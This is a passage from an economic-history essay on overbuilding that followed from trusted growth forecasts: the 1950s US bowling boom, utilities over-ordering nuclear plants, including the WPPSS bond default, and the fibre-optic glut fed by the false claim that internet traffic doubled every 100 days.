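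### The warnings of 1958 and 1959

Published reports showed signs of overbuilding well before the peak. The planners' report of May 1958 noted that some cities already had too many lanes. The proprietors' association thought an operator could make a profit with one lane for every 2,000 people. Manufacturers used figures of one lane per 1,500 people or even one per 500, which allowed for many more alleys. Several metropolitan areas already had one lane for every 900 people.

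A year later Time found that Chicago, Detroit and New York had been overbuilt. In Los Angeles, the owners of eight bowling centres within a radius of three and a half miles were fighting price wars. The article also reported a national average of one lane for every 1,900 people, which was within the limit of one per 1,500 that proprietors considered safe. About a year earlier the safe ratio had been one per 2,000, and the new figure was one of the manufacturers' own. The national average was also a poor guide for any one owner, whose customers had to come from nearby.

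By the early 1960s even the national average had passed the limit. The country had 130,800 lanes for about 180 million people, or one for every 1,400. Time's figures work out to about 300 bowlers per lane in 1959 and fewer than 190 a few years later. The estimates of bowlers are rough, and the planners thought that the industry inflated them, but bad counting alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Use per lane was probably falling while investors were still building.

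Bowling proprietors made a mistake similar to that of the shipowners studied by Greenwood and Hanson, who underestimated how their rivals would respond to a boom. A proprietor could be right that his suburb wanted a bowling alley, but he also needed to know how many other people were considering opening one. The two companies best placed to tell him were supplying all of them.

### When the owners could not pay

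Brunswick's company history calls the decline of the bowling industry in the early 1960s "unexpected". In November 1963 the company brought in a new president, Jack Hanigan, to deal with its finances. Alley owners were failing to pay for the pinsetters they had bought on credit, and in 1965 Brunswick started running bowling centres itself to recover some of the losses, taking over 131 that year.

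A company that sells on credit can report rising sales years before its customers pay. If demand falls short, it loses both new orders and the money it is owed. AMF kept ownership of the machines it leased, so its risk was somewhat different. When an alley failed, AMF lost the rent and got back a used pinsetter when few people wanted one.

Americans kept bowling. Case Western Reserve University counts about 51.8 million bowlers in 1971, compared with Time's estimate of 26.5 million in 1959, though the two counts may not use the same definition. The industry recovered in the late 1960s, and Brunswick's sales reached a record $450 million in 1969. As with the railways of the 1840s, demand kept growing, but owners had added capacity faster. League bowling began to lose popularity only in the 1980s, and by 2011 the country had 5,860 centres, about half as many as at the peak.

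By 1959 both manufacturers were building alleys abroad, from Sweden to Lebanon. Japan had an even sharper boom and bust. The number of lanes there fell by more than 80%, from 124,000 to 23,000, by the mid-1970s, according to *Bowling in Japan* (Hermolin, 2016).

### How much the leisure forecast mattered

People writing during the boom mostly credited the automatic pinsetter. The planners' report calls it the biggest factor in the industry's growth. The report also lists low cost, television coverage and more leisure time among the reasons for bowling's popularity, referring to leisure people already had. Time and Sports Illustrated also traced the boom to the pinsetter, and neither mentioned a shorter working week.

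Competition between two suppliers, one of them selling on credit, also fits the timing of the building boom better than a belief in growing leisure does. Working hours fell slowly throughout the 1950s, but building jumped after 1956. Advertising helped too. In 1958 AMF was spending $750,000 to sponsor 26 weeks of televised bowling, according to Sponsor (1958), a trade magazine for advertisers.

The people who filled the new lanes did not need a 24-hour work week to find time to bowl. Owners needed customers during the day, when most workers were busy, so they offered housewives free lessons, coffee and babysitting. The manager of an alley near Columbus, Ohio, told Time, "If we don't get the women we're through." Teenagers came in the afternoon and leagues in the evening, and workers at Texas Instruments started bowling at 4 a.m., when the night shift ended.

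Some investors did appeal to the forecast. General Drive-In, a chain of cinemas, planned to convert 15 theatres into bowling centres with more than 500 Brunswick lanes. At 1958 prices the equipment alone would have cost about $7 million. Its president, Philip Smith, called the plan an expansion into "an ever-growing leisure time market", according to *They're Rolling in the Aisles* (1962), an article in the cinema owners' trade magazine Boxoffice. His statement is good evidence of how he justified the plan, but he may also have had a more pressing reason. The same article says that economic conditions had forced some cinema owners to look for profits elsewhere. The planned lanes were less than half a percent of the national total.

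AMF used similar language about itself. By December 1960 it had been leasing out pinsetters for eight years. It was branching out in what Sponsor (1960) called the "leisure-time field", and wanted influential people to know how many other things it made. AMF seems to have used the idea of leisure to describe a business that the pinsetter had already created. A general belief in growing leisure may still have made bankers and shareholders less careful. That would be hard to detect in what companies said, and it would not explain why they chose bowling.

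### Boats and campers

The leisure forecast more clearly influenced Bangor Punta, an American conglomerate that bought makers of boats and recreational vehicles in the late 1960s. Its 1968 annual report, which includes a section called Bangor Punta's *Leisure Time* (1968), cited a study by the stockbrokers Merrill Lynch. The study attributed the boom in recreation partly to shorter working weeks, longer vacations and more three-day weekends. It forecast that Americans' disposable income would rise 56% by 1975, and that the market for pleasure boating would grow from 40 million to 58 million people by the mid-1970s.

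Bangor Punta bought Starcraft, which made boats and campers, in 1967, and later bought a houseboat builder, a houseboat rental franchise and a maker of motor homes. Its leisure companies brought in 24% of its revenue and 33% of its profit in 1968. It quoted a trade association's forecast that shipments of recreational vehicles would rise 400% in ten years, which requires growth of about 17% a year.

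These purchases did not depend on a 24-hour week, since a family with more money and the same free time can still buy a boat. Forecasts of rising incomes and forecasts of falling hours were easy to confuse because both predicted more spending on recreation, but investors had better reason to rely on rising incomes.

Brunswick bought its first two boat builders in 1960 and the maker of Mercury outboard motors in 1961, the year its shares peaked. Neither forecast covered the price of fuel, and the oil embargo of 1973 and 1974 hurt the company's marine-engine division, which had been one of its most profitable. By 2005 boats and engines brought in nearly 83% of Brunswick's revenue, and bowling and billiards together brought in 8%.

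## Electricity demand and nuclear plants, 1965 to 1983

From the electricity industry's early days until the early 1970s, Americans' electricity use doubled about every ten years, which is growth of about 7% a year. Utility planners came to rely on that rate. By the end of 1973, utilities and government agencies had ordered 218 nuclear reactors. Demand then grew by only 2.6% a year until 1982, and the buyers eventually cancelled nearly half of all the reactors they had ordered.

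### Why utilities trusted 7%

GAO's *Electricity Planning* (1980), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes an industry used to stability. Manufacturers built larger and larger generating units that needed less fuel for the same power, so utilities could lower their prices, and customers bought more. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), another study for Congress, most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by extending the past trend, without accounting for prices or economic growth. The method had worked very well, since demand had grown 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972.

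A new coal or nuclear plant took 8 to 14 years to complete, so a utility that expected a shortage in 1980 had to order one by about 1970. States gave utilities a monopoly and in return required them to supply every customer reliably. Utilities generally kept capacity about 20% above peak demand to cover repairs and breakdowns.

Regulation also rewarded building. State commissions set prices to cover a utility's costs plus a return on its invested capital, so a company with more plant could earn more profit. Home insulation reduced a utility's sales, and GAO found that utilities had little incentive to promote conservation. Most states approved investment plans with little scrutiny of the forecasts behind them. The states that examined the forecasts closely found faults, and their own estimates of future demand differed a good deal from the utilities'.

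This reward depended on regulators allowing a higher return than investors required. In the early 1970s utility shares sold for well above the book value of the companies' assets, so a dollar spent on a power station was worth more than a dollar to shareholders. By 1981 the average share sold for 70% of book value, so a utility that issued new shares to finish a plant made its existing shareholders poorer.

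### A 7% plan in a 2.5% world

Suppose a utility has a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts and plans ten years ahead. Demand will reach about 19,700 megawatts if it grows 7% a year, and 12,800 if it grows 2.5%. If the utility plans for 7% and growth turns out to be 2.5%, it ends up with 54% more capacity than it needs (1.07^10 ÷ 1.025^10 = 1.54). It adds capacity for 9,700 megawatts of extra demand when 2,800 would have been enough, so it builds about three and a half times as much new capacity as it needs.

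If the utility also kept the usual 20% reserve on top of its forecast, its capacity would end up 84% above peak demand. The national reserve stayed far below that level because utilities cancelled or postponed many plants, but it still rose from about 21% in 1973 to a peak of about 37%.

Higher prices caused much of the slowdown. After falling for 20 years, the price of electricity rose about 4% a year faster than inflation from 1970 to 1982, or 60% in all. Fuel prices rose sharply after the oil embargo of 1973, and new plants cost more than existing ones. Economists estimated that a 1% rise in price reduced demand by 0.1% to 0.2% at first, but by 0.5% to 1% in the long run, as people replaced appliances and factories replaced machines. On those estimates, a 60% rise would cut demand by 5% to 9% soon afterwards and by 21% to 38% eventually.

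A planner who looked only at the first year or two after a price change could easily have concluded that customers did not care about price. In 1984 nobody had yet established whether the long run meant four years or more than ten. The published estimates came from data that ended in 1972, and most price changes up to then had been cuts.

### The forecasts fall, slowly

Every year from 1974, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, combined its members' plans into a ten-year forecast of national demand. The middle column below gives the growth rates that the utilities forecast, taken from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* by NREL, a US government energy laboratory. The last column shows the forecasts that averaging the previous ten years' growth would have produced if demand had grown exactly 7.1% a year up to 1973 and 2.6% a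 year after that.

| Year of forecast | Utilities' forecast of annual growth over ten years | Average of the previous ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 1978 | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 1982 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 1984 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Utilities used various forecasting methods, but they revised their forecasts about as slowly as if they had all averaged the past ten years of growth. A ten-year average takes ten years to fully reflect a lasting change, which was roughly the lead time of a nuclear plant. A utility forecasting this way would fully accept that demand growth had slowed at about the time it finished the plants it had ordered just before the slowdown.

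The utilities lowered their forecast every year from 1977 to 1987. If they had used all the evidence each time, they would have been about as likely to raise the forecast as to lower it, and the chance of ten cuts in a row would have been roughly one in a thousand. Slow revision made more sense at the start. Electricity sales fell in 1974, but that was a recession year and followed an oil embargo, so planners had some reason to treat the drop as an exception. By 1980 they had seen several more years of slow growth, yet the utilities still told the Department of Energy that peak demand would grow 4.3% a year until 1989. That forecast implied building about 233 large plants at a cost of some $333 billion. The department expected growth of 2.06% a year up to 1983.

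On a chart, the successive forecasts form a fan, each below the last. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, asked whether forecasters should have predicted the slowdown, and compared the industry's forecasts with those from simple, well-established models. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, suggests they were too high because the economy grew more slowly than utilities expected, and because utilities either thought high electricity prices would not last or underestimated how much customers would cut back. Few people could have foreseen the slower economy or how long prices would stay high, but utilities could have studied how their customers responded to price.

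Utilities were just as slow to notice when demand picked up. When it revived in the second half of 1983, they attributed the growth to the weather and cut their forecasts again, according to *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand*. *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2004) found that NERC had underestimated growth in every forecast since 1983 that could be compared with actual demand. Critics of high forecasts were sometimes wrong too. *The Department of Energy's Electricity Policy Project* (GAO, 1984) faulted the department for assuming 3% growth when its own model gave 2.49%. The higher figure added more than 80,000 megawatts to the department's estimate of the capacity the country needed, but demand did grow about 3% a year in the 1980s.

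By then, utilities were partly choosing to revise their forecasts slowly. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, points out that a low forecast protected a utility from pressure to commit to another large plant. Utilities began to raise their forecasts after 1987, but by little more than the latest year's error. Later they went back to overestimating growth, by about 1% a year according to the Rocky Mountain Institute, a research group whose finding was reported by Utility Dive. They now have to judge how much power data centres will need.

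### Five reactors in Washington State

In 1957, publicly owned utilities in Washington State set up a joint agency, the Washington Public Power Supply System, to build power plants. By the mid-1960s it had built a small dam and was building a generating station beside a government reactor. By 1974 it had committed to building five large nuclear plants, three at Hanford in the east of the state and two at Satsop in the west.

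The plan came largely from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells electricity from the dams on the Columbia River. The region was running out of good dam sites, and in 1968 Bonneville and its customers proposed 20 nuclear plants and two coal plants by 1990. They assumed, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983), that demand would keep growing at its historical 7% a year through the 1970s, but it grew 4%.

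The regional forecasts were partly circular, although they looked like the combined judgement of many utilities. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a planning body that Congress created in 1980, explains in its history of the project that Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities that had no experts of their own. Those utilities reported the figures to a regional committee, which added them up and sent the total back to Bonneville. Some other utilities guessed their figures.

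Bonneville agreed to cover the cost of the first two plants and most of the third. If a utility owed Bonneville $20,000 a month for power and owed the Supply System $15,000 for its share of a plant, it paid the Supply System the $15,000 and Bonneville only the remaining $5,000. Bonneville recovered the difference by charging all its customers more. A federal agency's income therefore backed the bonds. New tax rules in 1972 ruled out this arrangement for later plants, so the Supply System needed the utilities themselves to guarantee plants 4 and 5. It asked them to sign non-cancellable contracts to pay for future capacity whether or not they needed it. Each utility would owe its share of the debt even if the Supply System never finished the plants.

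### The warnings of 1976

Seattle's city-owned utility was considering a 10% share in plants 4 and 5. An environmental group sued, and the city settled by commissioning an independent study of its future demand. The study, *Energy 1990*, was published in January 1976 and predicted that people would use less electricity as the price rose, and that conservation could meet much of the city's future need. The regional forecasters had assumed that customers would hardly notice a price rise of a few pennies per unit because power in the Northwest was so cheap, but at such low prices a few pennies was a very large percentage increase.

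Bonneville had paid for its own study from the engineering and architecture firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, which reported in July 1976 that conservation could cost as little as one-sixth of the price of the same amount of nuclear power. Bonneville held the study back until October, although reporters had already learned its conclusions, and then called it "full of holes".

In June Bonneville's administrator, Donald Hodel, warned utilities that by the mid-1980s the agency might be unable to supply all the power they needed. In July Seattle's council refused to join plants 4 and 5, but 88 other utilities signed. Their consulting engineers, using figures from the Supply System, had told them that the plants made economic sense. Some also wanted to depend less on Bonneville. Around the time of Hodel's warning, the manager of one utility said it was taking part only to prevent a regional shortage.

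By then even the plants' supporters had stopped forecasting 7%. The regional committee had been predicting growth of 4.9% a year. In February 1977 the Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee's *West Group Forecast* (1977) put the growth of peak demand at about 4.6% a year for the next decade, a total rise of 57%, compared with 97% at 7% a year. The Supply System sold its first long-term bonds for plants 4 and 5 in the same month.

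### Costs, prices and default

In July 1976 the Supply System told the 88 utilities that the two plants would cost $2.4 billion. A month later it raised that estimate by $540 million. Its estimate for all five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. The council's figures for the individual plants add up to slightly less.

| Plant | First estimate | Later cost or estimate | Outcome |
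| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Hanford | $1.0 billion | $4.3 billion | work stopped in 1982, 65% complete |
| 2, Hanford | $0.5 billion | $3.2 billion | opened in 1984 |
| 3, Satsop | $1.4 billion | $4.6 billion | work stopped in 1983, 76% complete |
| 4, Hanford | $1.4 billion | $3.6 billion | cancelled in January 1982 |
| 5, Satsop | $1.3 billion | $6.2 billion | cancelled in January 1982 |

Engineers were still designing the plants while contractors built them, so crews often had to stop and redo finished work. The Supply System also borrowed the money to pay interest on its earlier bonds instead of charging the utilities during construction. This kept customers' bills down, but by 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed for plants 4 and 5 went to interest.

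Bonneville did have to charge for the other three plants. It raised its rates four times between December 1979 and November 1983, to more than six times their earlier level. The average retail price of electricity in the region rose from 1.7 to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour over roughly the same period. Customers used less, which reduced the region's need for the plants. By 1983 forecasters expected demand to grow 2% a year until 2000.

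In May 1981 the Supply System concluded that it needed another $3 billion for plants 4 and 5 and probably couldn't borrow it. It stopped work, then cancelled both plants the following January. The 88 utilities now owed about $7 billion in principal and interest on them over 30 years. OPALCO's *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle* reports that one small co-operative's share was about $45 million, which would have raised its members' rates by 60%.

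Many of the utilities went to court to escape the contracts. In June 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal power to sign them. The court also held that the contracts did not oblige a utility to pay for a terminated project, according to Financial History (2022). In August the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest default on American state or local government debt until then. Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to *WPPSS*, a chronology in the trade newspaper The Bond Buyer.

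Investors had some warning of the legal risk. When the Supply System sold the first long-term bonds, its lawyers had approved the contracts of only 72 of the 88 utilities. The 16 utilities they were worried about together held only 4% of the plants, but the Washington ruling released the utilities that held almost all of the other 96%.

Courts upheld the contracts for plants 1, 2 and 3, so Bonneville's customers are still paying for all of them, including the two that the Supply System never finished. The final payment is due in 2044.

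### Orders and cancellations

American buyers ordered 259 reactors between 1953 and 1978 and cancelled 124 of them, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Orders peaked at 42 in 1973 and fell to 28 in 1974. Buyers placed only 13 more orders through 1978, none of which led to a working plant, and then ordered no reactors for the next 25 years. By the end of 1983 they had cancelled 107 reactors, after spending almost $10 billion in total (in 1982 dollars) at 26 of the abandoned sites.

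Slower demand can't fully explain the nuclear cancellations, because utilities had relied on the same forecasts for coal plants and cancelled fewer than half as many coal units in the same years. After inflation, nuclear plants due in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those that opened in 1971, while coal plants became about three times as expensive. Coal plants also had shorter lead times. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) lists slower demand growth among the main causes, along with difficulty in raising money, slow regulation, construction problems and doubts about nuclear power itself. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 added to those doubts. The forecast error left utilities with too many plants of every kind, and they chose which ones to give up largely on the basis of cost and lead time.

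### What the finished plants were worth

The reactors that utilities did finish ran much closer to capacity over time. They produced 54% of their maximum possible output in 1983 and 90% in 2002, when 104 reactors generated about a third more electricity than 112 had in 1990. They supplied a fifth of the country's power in 2002, and NucNet, a nuclear news service, reports that nuclear power's share is still 19%.

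For the original investors, those gains came late. At the 10% required return from the earlier network example, a dollar earned 20 years after opening is worth 15 cents on opening day. Good performance in 2002 shows that owners were right to keep the reactors running, but the decision to build them has to meet a harder test. Even the decision to keep a reactor running can be disputed. In 2013 one consultant calculated that closing Plant 2, the only one of the five that ever ran, and buying power elsewhere would save at least $1.7 billion over the plant's remaining life. Another firm, hired by the plant's owner, calculated that keeping it open would save $1.6 billion.

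The 7% forecast had also been right for decades. A planner who rejected it in 1965 would have been wrong for the next eight years and might have left customers without enough power. The National Academies observed that the growth rate of electricity use tends to fall as the total gets larger, so 7% growth had to end eventually, but planners could not tell from this when it would end. The orders up to 1973 look like reasonable decisions that turned out badly. The contracts of July 1976 are harder to defend, because the 88 utilities signed them in the same month that Seattle refused to sign, after studying how its customers would respond to price.

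## Fibre networks and the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, 1995 to 2002

The companies that built too many fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s trusted a growth rate that had held for about two years, whereas the utilities that ordered too many power stations had trusted one that had held for decades. More than a dozen companies spent heavily on laying fibre-optic cable, which carries data as pulses of light through thin strands of glass, between cities and under the oceans. Many of them and their investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but it was doubling about once a year. By the end of 2002, many of the builders were bankrupt.

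### Two years of explosive growth

Until the end of 1994 the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, paid for the internet's backbone, the long-distance lines that link local networks, and kept careful statistics on it. The backbone then carried about 15 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), and traffic had been doubling every year. Commercial companies took over just as web browsers and flat monthly fees brought millions of people online. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998), written at AT&T's research laboratory, estimates that the American backbones together carried about 1,500 terabytes a month by December 1996. That is a hundredfold increase in two years, or a doubling every 110 days.

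Capacity was short at first. Coffman and Odlyzko reported in 1998 that it took close to a year to get a private line carrying 45 million bits a second. Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network engineers in 2010 what they remembered of the period, and according to his summary of their replies, the surge quickly caught them unprepared. At one large internet provider, engineers routinely doubled the marketing department's forecasts before 1995, but at the height of the boom the marketers demanded twice the capacity the engineers thought necessary. Traffic growth slowed sharply in 1997, partly because suppliers could not deliver equipment and lines quickly enough. Providers then added a great deal of capacity in 1997 and 1998, which made it easy for people who saw the new lines going in to believe that traffic was still growing explosively.

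### How the claim spread

In 1997 Inktomi, which sold software for storing copies of web pages closer to their readers, published a paper on the economics of such storage. According to Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article, the paper reported that network traffic was doubling every 100 days and quoted Mike O'Dell on a "capacity crunch". O'Dell was chief scientist at UUNET, which ran one of the largest backbones and belonged to the telephone company WorldCom. Inktomi had a commercial interest in the claim, because a shortage of capacity gave customers a good reason to buy its software. Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out that Inktomi's data went no later than the end of 1996 and so covered only the years of exceptional growth.

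On 15 April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a survey of the internet's effect on the economy by Margherio, Henry and colleagues. The report stated as a fact on page 2 that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days, and on page 8 it gave the same figure as an estimate by UUNET. The endnotes for both statements lead to the Inktomi paper, though a reader could easily have counted them as two pieces of evidence.

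Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.6-fold a year (2^3.65), which fits badly with other figures in the same report. The number of computers connected to the internet had risen 52% in the year to July 1997, and the number of users had grown about 2.5-fold, from under 40 million during 1996 to over 100 million at the end of 1997. Each user would therefore have needed to move roughly five times as much data as a year earlier, mostly over the same slow modems. That might have been possible for one year, since people were spending more time online, but it could not have gone on for long.

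The Associated Press reported the same day that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said". A month later Curt (1998), a newspaper columnist, wrote in *Internet Info for Real People* that quotations from the report had spread quickly through the media, and that the 100-day sentence was the one that had stuck. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, also used the figure. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both agencies.

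By 2000 executives and officials were repeating the claim in several versions.

| Date | Who | What they said was doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2000 | Keith Mitchell, London Internet Exchange | traffic at the exchange, every 100 days or so |
| May 2000 | Mike O'Dell, UUNET | capacity of UUNET's network, every four months or so |
| September 2000 | Kevin Boyne, UUNET | internet usage, every three months for five years |
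| 2000 | Reed Hundt, former FCC chairman | data traffic in 1999, every 90 days |
| late 2000 | James Crowe, Level 3 | internet traffic, every three or four months |

Crowe, the head of Level 3, which was building a large fibre network, told financial analysts that traffic growth proved American fibre could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. In his 2001 slides, *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko calculated from statistics published by Mitchell's exchange that traffic there had taken between 180 and 230 days to double. Hundt changed his mind, and in 2002 he told Dreazen that traffic could never have justified so many huge networks.

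### What UUNET meant

People who worked in the industry still disagree about where the claim began and what it originally meant. Dreazen calls the Inktomi paper its first formal mention. Hecht's history of the industry's main trade meeting, *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*, traces it to a 1996 WorldCom report. The security blog TaoSecurity, in *Words Matter*, misreads the Commerce Department's endnotes and attributes the claim to a telephone interview with an employee of the market-research firm J.D. Power. That interview is in note 88, which concerns car sales.

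WorldCom conceded in 2002 that internet traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days. Its officials said the figure had referred to the capacity of UUNET's own network, and denied that the company had deliberately misled anyone. People familiar with UUNET told Dreazen that it had routinely counted capacity as traffic.

The documents mostly support the view that UUNET's executives were talking about capacity. In a talk at Stanford in May 2000, *Racing with an exponential or the dangers of linear thinking*, O'Dell explained that he measured capacity by multiplying the speed of each line by its length, because a very fast line a millimetre long would be of little use. By that measure, UUNET's capacity grew from about 38,000 units in mid-1998 to a little over 250,000 in mid-1999, doubling about every four and a half months.

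But listeners took claims about capacity to be about traffic. At a conference in 1998, the engineer Bob Lucky asked John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, about traffic growth. Sidgmore answered about capacity, and Odlyzko's account suggests that neither man noticed the difference. Jessica Yu, who worked at UUNET, remembered hearing O'Dell say that network traffic was doubling every 100 days, and she told Odlyzko she had taken him to mean UUNET's traffic rather than the whole internet's. Two other engineers recalled O'Dell saying nine months, and O'Dell remembered it that way too when one of them asked him. Odlyzko replied that he had never seen a document with that figure. Jeff Young, another engineer, thought traffic had doubled every 9 to 12 months and that the 100-day rate might have been a brief spike when UUNET connected a backlog of waiting customers.

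In September 2000, Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, told the *Washington Post* that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. His statement is harder to excuse because it was about usage, not UUNET's capacity.

O'Dell accepted by then that traffic was only doubling each year. In a November 2000 email, which Gregory Soo forwarded to other engineers, O'Dell argued that capacity still had to double about every four months to keep up, because any computer on the internet might need to reach any other, so the lines had to run to many places. Doubling every four months is eightfold growth a year. Capacity in O'Dell's unit equals traffic, times the average distance it travels, divided by utilisation. If traffic doubles each year while capacity rises eightfold, either the average distance quadruples every year or utilisation falls to a quarter of its previous level. Distances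 within one country can't keep quadrupling. If they stayed the same, lines that were full at the start would be running at under 2% of capacity three years later.

Odlyzko tested the claim against UUNET's website. In March 2001 the site advertised enough lines, measured in O'Dell's unit, to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. If capacity had grown eightfold a year since the end of 1994, the whole network would have had only about one mile of line at the end of 1994, which is absurdly little for a national network. Odlyzko's slide gives an eighth of a mile because he applied the eightfold growth once too often. O'Dell had already reported 250,000 miles for mid-1999. If capacity had kept doubling every four months, UUNET should have had about 32 times as much by March 2001, so either the website was badly out of date or the growth had stopped.

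### A check anyone could have made

Odlyzko published a simple test of the claim in *Internet growth* (2001), using the common version, in which traffic doubles every three months. At that rate, traffic would rise 16-fold a year, and about 17 million-fold (16^6) from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. The 15 terabytes a month of 1994 would have become about 250 million terabytes a month. Even if the world had 500 million internet users, an assumption Odlyzko considered generous, each would have needed to use about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night.

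Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits a second. They were online for less than an hour a day and averaged about 5,000 bits a second while connected, or about 200 bits a second averaged over the whole day. The claim was therefore wrong by a factor of about 7,000 for a typical home user. If traffic had doubled every 100 days instead of every three months, it would have grown 3.9 million-fold and each user would have needed about 360,000 bits a second, which is still 13 times the modem's top speed.

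Capacity could not have grown that fast for six years either. At the end of 1994 the backbone had slightly more capacity than two 45-megabit lines across the country. Multiplying that capacity by 17 million gives more than 600,000 coast-to-coast links of 2.5 gigabits a second, far more than all the fibre then in the ground could carry.

Anyone could have made this check well before 2001. It needed only the official traffic figure for 1994, a rough count of users and the speed of a modem, all of which were public. Sidgmore said in an interview early in 1998 that WorldCom's internet revenue was doubling every year while the bandwidth of its links was rising tenfold. Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out that both could be true only if something unusual was going on, since UUNET's prices had not fallen by anywhere near four-fifths.

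### What the measurements showed

No one had complete figures on internet traffic after 1994. When AT&T was a monopoly, it had published its traffic data to persuade regulators to approve its plans. Once carriers were competing, they treated such data as commercial secrets, and analysts had to piece together estimates from whatever carriers and manufacturers told them, as *Laser Focus World* described in an article on the "unsolved mystery" of internet traffic. In a November 2001 talk, *Internet measurement*, kc claffy, who ran a research group in San Diego that measured the internet, said that there had been no real data since 1995. In her view, the true growth rate had taken five years to become visible, and then only through sales of equipment and bandwidth.

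Coffman and Odlyzko estimated traffic at the end of 1997 in three ways. They first multiplied 20 million American home accounts by 25 hours a month and 5,000 bits a second, which gives about 1,000 terabytes a month, and at least doubled that to include offices. They then added up the published traffic at the public exchange points, where providers pass data to each other, and got about 1,200 terabytes a month. They guessed that 30% of backbone traffic passed through these points, which implies a total of 4,000. Finally, they used the carrier MCI's announcement that it was carrying 170 terabytes a week. MCI was thought to have 20% to 30% of the market, which implies a total of 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes a month.

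The three methods rest on different guesses and gave totals within a factor of two of one another. That difference is small compared with the disputed claim of a 12.6-fold rise in one year. The table compares these estimates, as Odlyzko later extended them to 2000, with the traffic that would have resulted from doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days after 1996 |
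| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 16.3 (measured) | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

Doubling every 100 days means growth of about 1,155% a year, and by the end of 2000 the claim overstated internet traffic by a factor of more than 1,000. Odlyzko estimated that traffic was doubling each year, using "doubling" loosely for any annual growth between 70% and 150%, and other researchers agreed with him to varying degrees. A joint study by J.P. Morgan and McKinsey also estimated growth of about 100% a year. The consulting firm RHK estimated 200%, still far below the claimed rate.

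Traffic grew steadily, at about the same rate, at institutions that kept good records over many years. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, incoming traffic rose from 453 megabytes a day in March 1993 to 24,676 in March 1998, or 2.2-fold a year, with no jump like the one on the American backbone in 1995 and 1996. The backbone's jump seems to have come mainly from new users rather than from existing users generating much more traffic.

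Many investors believed that people would use whatever capacity the builders supplied. Jack Grubman, an influential telecoms analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, compared bandwidth to an attic, which always fills up. The Swiss academic network SWITCH is a good test of this belief because its link to the United States was expensive and often congested. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic on the link rose about 20-fold (88% a year) and capacity about 100-fold (165% a year), so utilisation fell by about four-fifths. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, traffic grew a little faster for a short time and then returned to its usual growth rate.

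Odlyzko thinks that low utilisation is normal for data networks, because people pay for a fast response rather than to use a line's full capacity. They also buy powerful computers and leave them idle over 99% of the time. So a builder who knew that customers wanted faster lines could still wrongly expect them to fill those lines.

### Why the people who knew kept quiet

Most engineers at the large internet providers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. They could see how much traffic UUNET exchanged with their own networks, and they heard from suppliers and salespeople what UUNET was buying and which customers it was winning. In the replies Odlyzko collected in 2010, they recalled "rolling our eyes" at UUNET's figures. People who had joined the industry later, or who worked at small providers that were growing very fast, tended to believe the figures.

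Some industry veterans said they did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the claim useful because managers who wanted money for new lines did not have to justify their requests in detail if everyone thought the internet was growing extremely fast. Managers at Genuity, a smaller backbone company, decided not to contradict the claim in public because customers might conclude that Genuity was losing market share.

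At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Some customers had read Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates and asked about the difference, so the division's managers invited Odlyzko to explain. He persuaded them that traffic was only doubling each year. This should have been good news, because AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling instead of falling by more than half. Many people at the meeting seemed disappointed. Odlyzko thinks they had believed in the internet dream, and that a story about losing market share was a good way to get a bigger budget.

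Outsiders had some evidence too. Global Crossing, which was laying undersea cable, told investors that traffic was about doubling each year, while WorldCom was telling them at the same time that it was growing tenfold a year. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008) counts this discrepancy among the warning signals that the market ignored. Barbarino and Jovanovic's model of the telecom boom, in which investors behaved sensibly given what they knew, leaves out the better information that existed but did not reach them.

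### More data through the same glass

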